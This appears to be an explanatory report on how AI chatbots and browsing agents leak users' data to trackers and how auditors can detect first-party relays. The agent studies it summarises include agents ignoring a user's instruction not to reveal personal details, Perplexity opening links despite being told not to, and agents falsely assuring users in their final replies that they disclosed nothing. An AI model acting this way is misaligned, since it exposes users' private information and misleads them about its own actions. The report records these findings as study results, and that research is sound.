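The apps gave users less choice. MacSouverain reports that they had no cookie banner and that accepting the terms of use activated all tracking. According to Cornelißen, the researchers found no clear difference in tracking between free and paid accounts. They did not test the versions sold to businesses.

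### Links that anyone can open

A conversation's address reveals more when anyone who has it can open the page. LeakyLM reports that ChatGPT and Claude let only the owner open a conversation unless the owner had shared it. Perplexity had the same rule for account holders, but anyone with the address could open a conversation held without an account. On Grok, anyone with the address could open a conversation by default, and people without an account could not make theirs private.

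Cornelißen reports that shared conversations on all nine assistants opened without a login. Shared links are usually meant to work this way, but the owner may expect only the intended recipients to see the page. Nine outside companies had scripts on the sharing pages and could read the complete conversations.

Grok's sharing pages exposed messages through link previews. When someone posts a link on social media, the site often displays a preview image and a short description. For this preview, Grok created a screenshot of the conversation and put the words of the messages in the image's text description. TikTok's tracking pixel read this information and sent it to TikTok.

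MacSouverain gives an example in which the preview showed a question about a biopsy result and "stage 2" disease. The pixel ran only if the person opening the page accepted cookies. A user who had rejected cookies could therefore still have had their messages sent to TikTok if a friend opened the page and accepted cookies.

The IMDEA researchers placed links in conversations and monitored visits to those links to test whether anyone was opening the conversations. Cornelißen reports 70 visits to the links in Grok conversations, from 70 IP addresses in 14 countries, over periods ranging from hours to days. These visits are good evidence that people or automated programs had found the links, but they do not identify Meta or TikTok as the visitor. The assistant itself can also open links. Perplexity repeatedly visited links in its own conversations, even when the prompt told it not to.

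### Does sending a link leak the conversation?

LeakyLM's central claim was that tracking scripts could expose users' conversations because the scripts received the conversations' web addresses. IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026) quoted one of the researchers, Narseo Vallina-Rodriguez, saying that in some cases a link alone could grant access to a chat. A tracker that receives the address can load the chat if it is open to anyone with the link, but would see only a login page if the chat requires the owner's login.

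ndurner, in *LeakyLM: Your AI Assistant Is (Not) Leaking Your Conversations*, objected that the report's framing was more dramatic than its evidence. Only Grok and some uses of Perplexity combined leaked addresses with conversations that an outsider could open. For ChatGPT and Claude, the report had evidence of a narrower privacy problem, involving addresses, titles or topics, and identifying data. In ndurner's view, this did not amount to leaking conversations in the ordinary sense.

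The IMDEA researchers had conceded part of this in the report, writing that "we do not yet have evidence that conversations are read by trackers". They argued that the ability to read them was already a risk. Zahn reports that they made the same concession about the later study of nine services.

The objection is sound for a bare address that only its owner can open. It is weaker when the company also receives the chat's title, which can reveal the topic without anyone opening the chat. Some Perplexity addresses also revealed the topic because they contained roughly the first 30 characters of the user's question. An address ending in "early-signs-of-parkinsons" reveals a health concern even if the page is locked.

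LeakyLM's evidence supports different conclusions about the four services. Grok gave trackers addresses they could have used to read conversations, and Perplexity did so in some configurations before April 2026. ChatGPT gave Google a summary of the conversation. Claude gave Intercom an address and the user's identity, but Intercom could not use the address to read a conversation the user had kept private. TikTok received message text from Grok's sharing pages, so the dispute over links hardly matters there.

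### How the vendors responded

Perplexity stopped sending conversation addresses to Meta on 3 April 2026, a month before LeakyLM appeared. The researchers think a recent lawsuit may have prompted the change and do not attribute it to their own work. Oliveira and colleagues found that some of Perplexity's other tracking continued, with data still going to Datadog and Wingify in May.

The researchers informed xAI, Grok's developer, on 17 April. Cornelißen reports that xAI had not replied by the time of the later manuscript and that Grok conversations were still open by default on 10 September. OpenAI added a statement about third-party trackers to its privacy policy on 15 August, but the researchers do not know whether their work influenced this change.

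Bekos and colleagues saw larger changes. When their study began, ChatGPT and Grok both had trackers that collected conversation text, and both had removed them before the researchers submitted their paper. The team notified the other vendors whose services had leaked data. Manus, Kimi, QuillBot and SciSpace forwarded the findings to the responsible staff, while Genspark and ChatOn acknowledged receiving them. TheLawGPT fixed its leak by changing the settings of the tracker that had collected the titles.

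## What changes when the assistant browses the web itself?

In the tests of chatbot websites, the researchers did all the typing and clicking. A browsing agent is a program in which a language model operates a web browser, so it can open any site, fill in forms and press buttons for the user. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works. The software sends the model a description of the current page, the model outputs an action such as clicking a link, and the software carries it out. These steps repeat until the task is finished.

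### Which products exist, and who has audited them

The products change quickly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that the company has withdrawn its AI browser, Atlas, which it had scheduled to stop working on 9 August 2026. OpenAI now directs users to its desktop app and Chrome extension. Perplexity's Comet is a browser meant to replace the user's usual one, while Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, released in August 2025, is an extension. Google offers its Gemini assistant inside Chrome.

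Most published research on these products does not rely on recorded traffic. Ukani and colleagues tested eight agents in 2025, mainly by sending them to test pages and noting what happened there. Surfshark (2025), a VPN company, compared five AI browsers, including Chrome with Gemini, by reading privacy policies and app-store disclosures. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 agents, five of them browser-based, from public information and correspondence with developers. Unlike the audits of 20 and 42 chatbot websites, none of these studies counted the companies that the browser contacted.

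### The user's browser or the vendor's

An agent can operate a browser on the user's own device or one on the vendor's servers. OpenAI offers both, as OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* and its other help pages explain:

| Option | Where the browser runs | Cookies and logins |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome extension | User's computer | The user's existing Chrome profile |
| Browser built into the desktop app | User's computer | Separate from Chrome |
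| Cloud browser | A remote computer | Separate from the user's device |

With Comet and Claude for Chrome, too, only the browser runs on the user's device. Seven of the eight agents that Ukani and colleagues tested worked only with a model on someone else's server, so they had to send information about each page to that server.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find cheap glucose test strips at the made-up shop.example, whose pages contain a script from the tracker stats.example. The task produces these exchanges:

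| Step | Local browser | Remote browser |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The user gives the instruction | Device to vendor | Device to vendor |
| 2. The model chooses to open the shop | Vendor to device | Within the vendor's systems |
| 3. The browser loads the shop's page | Device to shop.example | Vendor's browser to shop.example |
| 4. The page's script reports the visit | Device to stats.example | Vendor's browser to stats.example |
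| 5. The software describes the page to the model | Device to vendor | Within the vendor's systems |
| 6. The agent searches for test strips | Device to shop.example, then to stats.example | Vendor's browser to shop.example, then to stats.example |
| 7. The user receives the answer | Vendor to device | Vendor to device |

An interception proxy on the device can record every step when the browser is local. With the remote browser, the proxy records only steps 1 and 7, plus any progress reports the vendor sends in between, so the visited site and its tracker never appear in the device's traffic. The number of outside companies in the census falls from two to zero, although both companies still receive the same search.

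The remote design offers some privacy. The tracker receives the remote computer's IP address and a separate set of cookies, so it can't easily connect the search to the user's earlier browsing. That protection weakens if the user signs in to the shop, or if the remote browser keeps its cookies for the next task. OpenAI says that a cloud session may remain active for later tasks.

Signing in also sends a password to a remote computer. According to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, passwords typed into ChatGPT's secure form go straight to the cloud browser and the model can't see them. An auditor could record the password leaving the device but could not check whether the model has access to it.

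Auditors can learn something about a remote browser by sending it to a test site that displays or records what each visitor's browser sends. Ukani and colleagues used a public test site to find that Director, a cloud agent from the company Browserbase, was using a version of Chromium that was 16 major releases out of date. For *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), Kang, Jeong and colleagues built their own site, which also records clicks and mouse movements. Its script normally waits until the visitor leaves the page to send these records, so that its own requests don't get mixed up with the agent's. But a test site can't show what the same browser sends to the trackers on Amazon.

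### Private details in an ordinary request

When the browser runs locally, the auditor can see its traffic with a shop, but counting recipients can still miss a serious disclosure. Suppose the user pastes in an email that mentions both diabetes and a recent divorce, and the agent searches the shop for "glucose test strips for recently divorced women". The agent has to contact the shop to do the task, so the eTLD+1 rule counts the shop as one third party whether or not the search mentions the divorce.

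A search for seeded values would find both "divorced" and "glucose" in the request, but the shop needs "glucose" to find the product. The auditor therefore has to decide which details the task required.

In *SPILLAGE*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents reveal details a task does not require. They wrote 180 shopping tasks for Amazon and eBay, each with an invented customer. They gave each customer ten attributes and sorted them by hand into relevant and irrelevant. A language model then worked the attributes into a chat, a forwarded email or a direct request. Two open-source agent programs, Browser-Use and AutoGen, attempted every task with each of three OpenAI models, for a total of 1,080 runs.

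Another model, GPT-4o mini, examined each action for irrelevant details. The researchers distinguished details that the agent typed from those it revealed by clicking or scrolling, and details it stated from those an observer could infer. With GPT-4o operating Browser-Use, they counted:

| How the agent revealed the detail | Example | Amazon | eBay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed, stated | Searching for products for "recently divorced women" | 182 | 58 |
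| Typed, implied | Searching for products for a "single mom" | 325 | 62 |
| Clicked, stated | Choosing a "Recently Divorced" filter | 905 | 28 |
| Clicked or scrolled, implied | Browsing a section for single mothers | 45 | 58 |

The paper's main claim is that agents reveal five times as much through clicks and other actions as through typing. That ratio compares Browser-Use's 905 stated disclosures through clicks on Amazon with its 182 through searches. If implied details are included, the ratio falls to slightly under two to one. On eBay, Browser-Use revealed more by typing, while AutoGen made 342 stated disclosures through clicks and 46 through typing. The paper's totals are also inconsistent. Its introduction gives 1,151 stated disclosures through clicks for GPT-4o on Amazon, but its results table gives 905 for Browser-Use and 223 for AutoGen, or 1,128 together.

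How worrying the counts are depends on what Roh and colleagues labelled irrelevant. In one example, a customer asks for test strips with Bluetooth, and the researchers count a search for Bluetooth strips as oversharing, though many users would say the assistant was following instructions. They report that all three models largely kept irrelevant health information out of their searches but included lifestyle preferences. The total therefore counts details such as a preference for premium brands together with facts that could do real harm.

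The scoring may also overstate what the shop could learn, because GPT-4o mini received the customer's full instruction and the agent's stated next goal, which the shop would not see. It also scored logs of the agent's actions rather than recorded requests. A scroll, for example, may send nothing unless a script on the page reports it. The experiment is good evidence that agents act on irrelevant details, but it does not measure how many of those details reached a tracker.

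In a small test with 13 customers, telling the agent to ignore irrelevant information raised the oversharing rate from 58.9% to 86.0%. Removing that information before the run raised task success by up to 17.9 percentage points, although success with Browser-Use was judged from the model's own output.

Roh and colleagues also tested three commercial products by hand, using ten prompts full of personal details. They saw no irrelevant details in the searches made by Brave's AI browsing feature or by Atlas, which is no longer available. Comet pasted large parts of the user's text into search boxes. On a site for finding therapists, it entered an entire email describing childhood abuse. Ten prompts are too few to show how often Comet does this, and three of the four researchers had ties to Brave, a competitor.

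Some agents also give users' personal details to sites that request them. Ukani and colleagues told agents about an invented user, Sarah, then asked them to find the cheapest shoes. Director and Claude Computer Use, an agent that controls a whole desktop, gave a shoe page Sarah's email address, login details, race and sexual orientation, even when the page showed the price without them. Director also entered a credit card number. Claude for Chrome disclosed only her age and postcode, and only when the page required them before showing the price.

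An agent can reveal a fact it learned on one site through the option it chooses on another. *AGENTTELL* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having agents read a private fact on one site and then do a task on a second. The second site offered an option for each possible fact and a general option that worked equally well. The user had told the agent not to give any website their personal details. Agents that had read about a user's affiliation, such as membership of a trade union, registered the user for an event through that organisation in 90.3% of sessions. Across all 20 kinds of fact, agents made the revealing choice in 61.1% of sessions. The experiment also included sessions in which the agent had not learned the fact, because an agent that always picked the union would otherwise appear to leak it.

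### Who caused the request?

Requests from a local browser can come from the user's clicks, the page's scripts, the agent or the browser itself. *MINT* (2026), a study of AI network traffic, found that a single prompt typed into a chatbot's website produced several simultaneous connections, while the same prompt sent to the model's API used one. An agent adds the traffic of every page it opens.

When an agent clicks a link, the browser sends much the same request as when the user clicks it, with the same cookies. For an extension such as Claude for Chrome, an auditor can use the Origin header to identify background requests to the vendor, but not to tell whether the agent's click caused a page's requests. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) note in *FP-Agent* that websites face the same difficulty, since a local agent uses the user's own network and an ordinary browser. The researchers could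 still distinguish seven agents from people by behaviour, such as pasting text instead of typing it or jumping straight to a button. An auditor who has only the requests lacks most of those clues.

The browser's own requests can also look like the assistant's. In June 2026, Comet sent Perplexity the address of each page the user opened, as part of a request for search suggestions, even with the assistant and the reporting settings turned off. An auditor who recorded only a session with the agent would probably attribute those requests to the agent.

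Auditors can separate the sources by adding them one at a time:

| Test session | Sources of requests |
|---|---|
| Blank page, assistant off | Browser |
| Task done by hand, assistant off | Browser, page and user |
| Task done by hand, assistant on but unused | The same, plus the idle assistant |
| Task done by the agent | Browser, page and working agent |

If a request appears only in the last session, the agent probably caused it. Advertising varies from one visit to the next, so the auditor needs to repeat each session several times. The person doing the task by hand must also open the same pages as the agent and give the same answer to each cookie banner, because that answer could change which trackers load. Ukani and colleagues found that when a page showed nothing until the visitor answered its banner, four agents, including ChatGPT Agent, accepted all cookies, while Claude for Chrome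 and Director rejected them.

The comparison should use the same browser throughout. Ukani and colleagues compared Chromium-based agents with ordinary Chrome, which is a sensible way to find out whether users are worse off than before. But Comet has a built-in blocker that stopped every analytics and error-monitoring resource in their test, so a census would find fewer trackers in Comet than in Chrome even if the agent did nothing.

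Websites may also respond differently to software than to people. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) describes an experiment to measure this on 2,000 sites by comparing ordinary crawlers, AI-driven crawlers and human visitors. The AI-driven crawlers run both with and without home internet addresses, to separate the effect of the network from that of the agent.

### Matching requests to actions

The steps used to audit chatbot websites still work for a local browser. The auditor can decrypt the traffic, search it for seeded values, identify each recipient's owner and count the trackers. These steps can show that stats.example received the word "divorced".

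To find out why a request contains a seeded word, the auditor also needs the user's instruction and a timed record of what the agent opened, typed and clicked. If the agent typed the word into the search box, the record will show that action just before the request. The record also helps the auditor interpret requests that contain no seeded words. Clicking a "Recently Divorced" filter might send the shop only "filter=17", which a search for "divorced" would miss.

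Auditors can sometimes rebuild this record from the traffic. *AudAgent* (2025) describes a tool that captures the exchanges between an agent on the user's machine, its language model and outside services, then extracts the prompts and the actions the model requested. This works only if those exchanges pass through the device in a form the tool can read. With a remote browser, the auditor must rely on whatever record the vendor provides. The agent's own summary is a poor substitute. Shahriar and colleagues found that in 34.5% of the sessions in which an agent had revealed a private fact, its final reply assured the user that it had disclosed nothing.

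## How can data reach a tracker through the assistant's own domain?

When Lark, the invented assistant at larkchat.example, sent a chat's title to google-analytics.com, the address identified the recipient. Lark's vendor could instead have the browser send the title to a first-party relay, an address on Lark's own domain that passes data on to the analytics company. An auditor can still record the request and find the title in it, but the recipient counts as a first party under the eTLD+1 rule. The number of third parties falls by one, even though the same company may receive the same title.

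### Three kinds of relay

Suppose Lark's vendor wants to send chat titles to the made-up tracker stats.example. It can give the tracker's server a name under Lark's domain, a technique called CNAME cloaking:

1. The vendor creates the subdomain metrics.larkchat.example and adds a CNAME record, an entry in the domain name system (DNS) that makes one name an alias for another. The record points to lark.stats.example.
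2. Lark's page sends the title to metrics.larkchat.example.
3. The browser looks up that name. DNS follows the alias and returns the numerical address of the tracker's server.
4. The browser connects to that server and delivers the title.

The auditor records a request to metrics.larkchat.example/event?title=Grapefruit+and+statins. The server that receives it belongs to the tracker, so the title reaches the tracker without a second transfer. The browser uses the domain name to decide which cookies to send, so it also attaches any that Lark has set for its whole domain. In *The Devil is in the Details*, Fouad, Santos and Laperdrix (2024) examined 474 subdomains that were hosted by outside organisations and handled identifying cookies. Of these, 119 received an identifying cookie that a different outside company had set.

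The vendor can also use a reverse proxy, a server that accepts requests and forwards them to another server:

1. Lark's page sends the title to larkchat.example/t/event.
2. Lark's server receives it. A rule on the server forwards everything that arrives under "/t/" to stats.example.
3. The tracker replies to Lark's server, which passes the reply back to the browser.

Here the auditor records a request to the same server that runs the chat. That server sends the data to the tracker's server, and the auditor cannot observe this transfer. The tracker receives the IP address of Lark's server, and it receives the user's address only if Lark's server includes it in the forwarded data.

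The most flexible relay is a server-side tag container. A tag is code that reports to an analytics or advertising company, and a tag manager lets a site's owner choose and configure tags in one place. *You Can't Trust Your Tag Neither* (Mertens, Bielova and colleagues, 2025) describes the ordinary version of Google Tag Manager, which is present on 52% of the million most popular websites. This version packs the chosen tags into a script called a container. The visitor's browser downloads and runs the container, and each tag contacts its own company.

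In August 2020 Google released a public test version of a container that runs on a server instead. On Lark it would work like this:

1. Lark's page runs Google's analytics script, which the vendor has set to report to gtm.larkchat.example.
2. The browser sends that address one request, ending in /g/collect?v=2&tid=G-ABC123&cid=1834020512.1731024000&dt=Grapefruit+and+statins. Here "tid" identifies Lark's analytics account, "cid" identifies the browser, and "dt" is the page's title.
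3. The container, on a server that the vendor owns or rents, reads the request and hands the data to its tags.
4. Each tag rewrites the data in the format its company expects and sends it there.

The auditor records only the request in step 2, but that request can trigger several transfers. *SST-GUARD* (Jazlan, Gamero-Garrido et al., 2026) reports that one container can send data to Google, Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and Reddit at the same time. The vendor can also delete the title before step 4, or combine it with information the server already holds. The browser's request would look the same in all these cases.

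### Speed, control and ad blockers

Companies have good reasons to put another organisation's server behind their own name. *A machine learning approach for detecting CNAME cloaking-based tracking on the Web* (2020) notes that websites commonly use CNAME records with content delivery networks, which keep copies of a site's files on servers around the world. This shortens loading times, cuts bandwidth costs and keeps the site available if one server fails. Fouad and colleagues found 996 new subdomains hosted by an organisation other than the site's own, 522 of which neither sent nor received an identifying cookie. The most common names among the 522 included "img", "cdn" and "api", which suggest ordinary delivery of images and data.

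Google argues that server-side containers make a page run faster, because the browser contacts one server instead of many, and give developers control over what they collect. Simo Ahava, an analytics developer, writes in *Server-side Tagging In Google Tag Manager* that a site can run its analytics and marketing without loading any third-party code in the browser, and can check the data before forwarding it. For a chatbot, this would be an improvement on session replay, since a container can receive and forward only a count of visits.

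A vendor may not use that control. The SST-Guard paper argues that the privacy benefit is small, because ordinary tracking scripts already have settings that limit what they collect. It also quotes companies that promote server-side tools as a way around blocking. Microsoft, for example, advertises that its version works even when "browser restrictions or ad blockers" limit tracking in the browser.

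Blocking lists work best when a tracker uses the same domain everywhere. One rule blocks google-analytics.com on every site that contacts it. A relay has a different address on each site, so a list may need a separate rule for each one, and a rule that blocks too much can break the site.

In practice, relays avoid the lists less often than this suggests, because most website owners keep the default settings. The SST-Guard researchers collected 40,199 requests that carried Google Analytics data to relays, and the EasyPrivacy list would have blocked 93.5% of them. Its rules matched Google's usual path, "/g/collect", or the usual order of the parameters. But on 166 sites it would have blocked none of the requests. The list's maintainers added 26 rules in November 2026 after the researchers reported the gaps. An auditor who checks full URLs against EasyPrivacy can therefore find many relays that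 a list of tracker domains would miss.

### The relays on ChatGPT and Copilot

Jazlan and colleagues saw two apparent cases among the chatbots they tested. ChatGPT's page sent requests to addresses beginning with chatgpt.com/ces, and their data included fields related to the monitoring service Datadog and the experiment service Statsig. Copilot's page sent session replay data from Microsoft Clarity to copilot.microsoft.com/cl/eus2-g/collect. The researchers counted both as first-party traffic.

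The ChatGPT fields are good evidence that the page collects data in a form those two companies' tools use, but they do not show that either company received it. OpenAI's server might forward everything, remove some fields first, or keep the data for its own engineers. A recording made in the browser would be identical in each case. The address alone also does not establish whether data that reached Statsig went to an outside company, since OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it was buying Statsig.

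With Copilot, the likely recipient matters less than the contents of the requests, because Microsoft owns both the chatbot and Clarity. Even a direct request to clarity.ms would have counted as platform-party traffic. Clarity's data included message identifiers and the order in which the messages appeared on the page. Microsoft could presumably use this data to match a replay to a conversation it already stores. The requests contained no readable conversation text, so the relay could not have passed any on from them.

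An auditor can report such a request as "first party, data in Datadog's format, onward recipient unknown". This leaves the request out of the third-party count but still discloses it to the reader.

### What DNS records give away

CNAME cloaking is the easiest relay to expose, since anyone can look up a DNS record. In *Towards Understanding First-Party Cookie Tracking in the Field*, Demir, Theis and colleagues (2022) modified Firefox to record every DNS lookup. If tracking.foo.com was an alias for cloaked-party.com, they replaced the first name with the second in the recorded address and compared the result with EasyList and EasyPrivacy. DNS records can change over time and differ between countries, so an auditor should save them during the test session.

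Using this approach, *The CNAME of the Game* (Dimova, Acar and colleagues, 2021) found cloaking on 9.98% of the 10,000 most popular sites, according to the SST-Guard paper, and its use grew by 21% over 22 months. But the method works only when the alias leads to a known tracker, and newer relays often have no such alias. The SST-Guard paper found a Google Analytics relay on a subdomain of 5,152 sites. Only 26.5% of these used a CNAME record, which usually pointed to a general hosting service, such as Google's or Amazon's cloud, or to Stape, a company that hosts tag containers. The other 73.5% used an ordinary address record, which gives the server's numerical address directly, so there was no alias to follow.

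An auditor can still check who owns that IP address. For 82.7% of the relays with ordinary records, the owner differed from the company hosting the main website. Such a mismatch is a reason to look closer, but many harmless subdomains have one too, and a server in Google's cloud may belong to any of Google's customers.

A DNS lookup cannot detect a relay on a path, because larkchat.example/t/event has the same DNS record as the rest of larkchat.example. ChatGPT's and Copilot's endpoints are both relays on a path.

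### Comparing a site with its former self

Fouad and colleagues looked for trackers that had disappeared from a site at about the time a new subdomain appeared. They had crawled the 10,000 most popular sites in March 2020, five months before Google released its server-side container. They crawled the same sites again in May 2022, using two machines so that they could tell which cookies identified a particular visitor. Both periods' crawls succeeded on 7,367 sites, which the researchers narrowed down in stages:

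| Test | Sites remaining |
|---|---|
| The site has a subdomain that was absent in 2020 | 4,302 |
| A different organisation hosts that subdomain | 767 |
| The subdomain sets or receives an identifying cookie | 389 |
| It receives parameters or cookies that at least two vanished trackers used to receive | 28 |

The site of the medical journal *BMJ* was one of the 28. Its pages no longer contacted Google Analytics, but the subdomain analytics.bmj.com, hosted by Google, set a cookie with the same name and structure as Google Analytics' own. The browser then sent the identifier in that cookie to doubleclick.net, Google's advertising domain. The researchers "strongly believe" that the subdomain concealed Google Analytics. That inference is reasonable, though they did not see the subdomain's server contact any other server.

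The 28 sites are a minimum. The crawler never accepted a cookie banner, so it missed any relay that starts only after consent. The last test also requires the old trackers to disappear, so it would miss a site that keeps them alongside a server container. Google's *Client-side tagging vs. server-side tagging* presents the container as a complement to a site's existing tags.

A more basic problem with using the method on AI assistants is that ChatGPT and most of its competitors did not exist in March 2020, so there is no earlier version to compare. If a vendor has used a relay since launch, no trackers will have disappeared for auditors to notice. Auditors could start keeping recordings now, which would at least expose vendors that later move their trackers behind relays.

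### Searching for names and reading containers

The names of a request's parameters may also indicate its purpose. The SST-Guard paper describes a 2025 study of European pharmacy websites in which Moti and colleagues collected 36 parameter names common to requests started by Google Tag Manager, then searched for those names in requests to each site's own subdomains. They confirmed a match by checking whether another organisation hosted the subdomain. The method fails if the site's owner renames or encodes the parameters, or if the relay uses a path on the main domain instead of a subdomain.

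Parameter names in a request can sometimes hint at further recipients. SST-Guard reports parameters such as "ep.fb_event_name" in requests formatted for Google Analytics, which suggests that the site also shares events with Facebook. Another parameter, in 24.2% of the requests, indicated a Google feature that often involves sending hashed email addresses or phone numbers. Neither parameter proves a transfer, but an auditor could ask the vendor about both.

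An auditor can inspect a site's Tag Manager container instead of its traffic, because a browser has to download the container before running it. In a 2026 study, a team led by Gilles Mertens searched these containers for tags set to report to a server-side container. The team found 3,095 candidate domains from 80,600 websites, according to the SST-Guard paper. This method can reveal a relay even if the auditor's session never triggers it. However, the browser's container includes only the relay's address, and the list of companies the relay supplies stays on the server. The method also misses sites that use Google's analytics script without Tag Manager, and sites that calculate the relay's address while the page is running.

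### SST-Guard: recognising the values

A site's owner can rename "cid" to "x7" without much trouble. The value is harder to change, because Google Analytics expects an identifier in a particular form. SST-Guard, a free Chrome extension, uses this to find Google Analytics data wherever the browser sends it:

1. The researchers crawled the 10,000 most popular sites, accepted cookies, scrolled, clicked and opened one further page on each. They saved the requests, the cookies and the variables that scripts had left in the page's memory.
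2. They took the 25 most common parameters in requests sent openly to Google Analytics and removed those that only recorded times. For each of the rest they wrote a template, a pattern that matches its values. One template matches identifiers such as 1834020512.1731024000, made up of eight to ten digits, a dot, and a second number beginning with 17.
3. They tightened the templates until none matched the values of other parameters. This left 23 templates for requests, five for cookies and ten for variables.
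4. For each request, the program notes which templates match. If xᵢ is 1 when template i matches and 0 when it does not, the program calculates a score between 0 and 1:

   p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₃x₂₃))

5. The weights w and the constant b come from training on the recorded requests. The program learned to give high scores to requests that went to Google Analytics and low scores to all others, without seeing the address.
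6. On a new site, a request that scores at least 0.7 but goes to the site's own domain is probably a relay.

Separate classifiers do the same for cookies and variables, so the program has other evidence if a site disguises its requests.

Testing SST-Guard required sites known to use relays. Tag Assistant, Google's own tool for developers, reports where Google's script sends each event, and it identified 403 such sites among the 10,000. On the test data, 98.25% of the requests SST-Guard flagged were correct, and it caught 97.52% of those it should have flagged. Using all three kinds of evidence, it recognised 401 of the 403 sites. The classifier that used only cookies caught every relay, but only 44% of the sites it flagged had one, because many sites carry leftover Google cookies without sending any analytics.

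These scores are slightly flattering. The researchers lowered the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 after seeing which relays the program had missed in the same test data. They then made a fresh crawl of the 10,000 sites, on which Tag Assistant found 479 with relays, and compared three methods:

| Method | Evidence used | Correct relay address found |
|---|---|---|
| Moti and colleagues | 36 parameter names | 116 sites (24.2%) |
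| Mertens and colleagues | Tag Manager containers | 248 sites (51.8%) |
| SST-Guard | Format of the values | 455 sites (95.0%) |

SST-Guard is clearly the best of the three at finding Google Analytics relays. But Tag Assistant detects only sites that run Google's own script, which are the most likely to produce values in Google's format, so the number of custom-built relays SST-Guard misses is unknown. Tag Assistant also reports only the address the browser sends an event to, so even the confirmed cases include no record of the relay contacting Google.

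SST-Guard found relays on 6,314 of the 150,000 most popular sites. The researchers report this as 4.2%, but they ran the program on only 128,222 of the sites, so the rate among tested sites is 4.9%. About 82% of the relays used a subdomain and 18% used a path. On 223 sites, the browser encoded the whole request in base64, using a Stape product that the researchers say removes the readable parameters. The request classifier caught only seven of these sites, but 216 could be identified from their cookies and variables. An auditor who decodes base64 before searching, as Jazlan and colleagues did on chatbots, could read such requests directly.

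*From Third-Party to First-Party* (Böttger, Khouja and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure, with first-party or server-side tracking on over 54% of about 25,000 sites. Böttger and colleagues looked for long-lasting identifying cookies that belonged to the site itself, and for scripts that used them. Google Analytics sets such a cookie even when it reports straight to Google, so the figure includes many sites without a relay. About 92% of the requests for these scripts went openly to third parties. They acknowledge that they cannot observe what happens on the servers and assume that a matching component exists there. Their figure is better evidence of how common first-party tracking cookies have become than of how many sites use relays.

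### A relay with its own data format

None of these methods would help much with ChatGPT's endpoint. The endpoint is a path on chatgpt.com, so it can't be identified from DNS records, and SST-Guard has templates only for Google Analytics. SST-Guard would be hard to extend to Meta, TikTok, Snapchat or Reddit, because those companies offer no equivalent of Tag Assistant to test it against. Jazlan and colleagues noticed the requests because they contained recognisable Datadog and Statsig fields. If OpenAI had renamed the fields and changed the form of their values, the same data would have looked like any other message to chatgpt.com.

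Suppose Lark's vendor writes its own script, which sends larkchat.example/api a message containing only "e=17" and a random-looking session number. The server uses a table to translate event 17 into "asked about heart medication" and reports that to an advertising company in the format that company uses. The auditor would see that the browser contacted Lark, when, and how much data it sent, but a search of the message for seeded values would find nothing.

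The auditor might learn more from the script, since the browser has to run it. Its code could show that it sends event 17 after a question about medicine, though not what the server does with the number. Repeating the session with a prompt about gardening would show whether the number changes with the topic. *SoK* (2025), a survey of web-tracking research, suggests comparing traffic this way and also asking the websites to cooperate.

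Even the extra message is optional, because Lark's server already has the prompt and can work out the topic from that.

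## What can traffic from the device show about what the vendor's server does next?

Suppose Lark has a competitor called Wren, whose website runs the same code. A user asks both assistants whether grapefruit is safe with statins. Each page sends the prompt and an account number to its own vendor's server, receives the same answer, and contacts no other server. Lark's vendor then deletes the prompt, while Wren's vendor keeps it and sells it to a data broker a week later, along with the user's email address.

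An auditor who decrypted both sessions would have two recordings that differ only in the vendors' addresses and some random session numbers. The census would show zero third parties for each. A better search or classifier would not help, because any method that uses only the recordings must give the same result for both vendors.

### The argument and what it assumes

Probabilities make the point more exactly. Let S mean that the vendor sells prompts, let R be the recording, and let p be how likely the auditor thought S was before the test. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives

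P(S | R) = P(R | S) × p / [P(R | S) × p + P(R | not S) × (1 − p)].

If the recording is equally likely whether or not the vendor sells prompts, P(R | S) and P(R | not S) are equal, so they cancel and the answer is p. An auditor who began with a 30% suspicion still has a 30% suspicion after examining the recording.

This holds under four conditions:

- Both apps send the same requests.
- Both servers return the same replies.
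- Nothing else the servers do changes what the auditor records, then or later.
- The auditor has no evidence besides the recordings.

The first condition may be unrealistic, since companies that sell data probably also write apps that collect more of it. If so, a page full of trackers is some reason to distrust the vendor's server as well. But that is a guess about the company's habits, and a vendor that wants to pass an audit can have its app send only the prompt, which is what it plans to sell.

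Fouad and colleagues point out that a server that receives a user's identifier will not necessarily share it with partners. An auditor therefore can't tell from the device's traffic alone whether Wren's server shares identifiers, and shouldn't treat that traffic as proof that it does.

A recording of the traffic can rule out some of what a vendor might have learned from the session. If the app didn't upload the user's photos during the session, the vendor can't sell photos from it.

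### When the server leaves a trace

The second and third conditions sometimes fail, which gives the auditor some evidence of what the server did. A reply may contain a detail that the browser did not send again, such as the invented pet's name, or the location of a file that the server fetched, as with Perplexity's extension. Calling an outside tool can also delay a reply, and AgentPrint relied on this kind of pattern.

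Other traces appear later, such as a marketing email to an address that the auditor gave only to Wren. The requests may also contain hints of a relay, like the Datadog fields in ChatGPT's traffic.

These traces can show that a server kept or shared something, but a server can do both without leaving any. For example, Wren's vendor could keep stored prompts away from its language model and sell them only to buyers who never contact users. Deletion is even harder to confirm, because a server that has deleted one copy may still have another.

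### Forwarding prompts to a model provider

Vendors that use another company's language model usually forward prompts from their own servers, which can benefit the user. According to *How does Duck.ai protect my privacy?*, DuckDuckGo removes metadata containing personal information, such as the IP address, before it forwards a prompt. OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral then receives a request that appears to come from DuckDuckGo. If the user's browser contacted OpenAI directly, OpenAI would receive the IP address and could set a cookie. Forwarding does not remove a name that the user types into the prompt.

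Jazlan and colleagues relied on DuckDuckGo's policy for their account of how Duck.ai removes IP addresses, because they could not have tested this from the browser. Their recording of the browser's traffic would be the same if DuckDuckGo forwarded every user's IP address along with the prompt.

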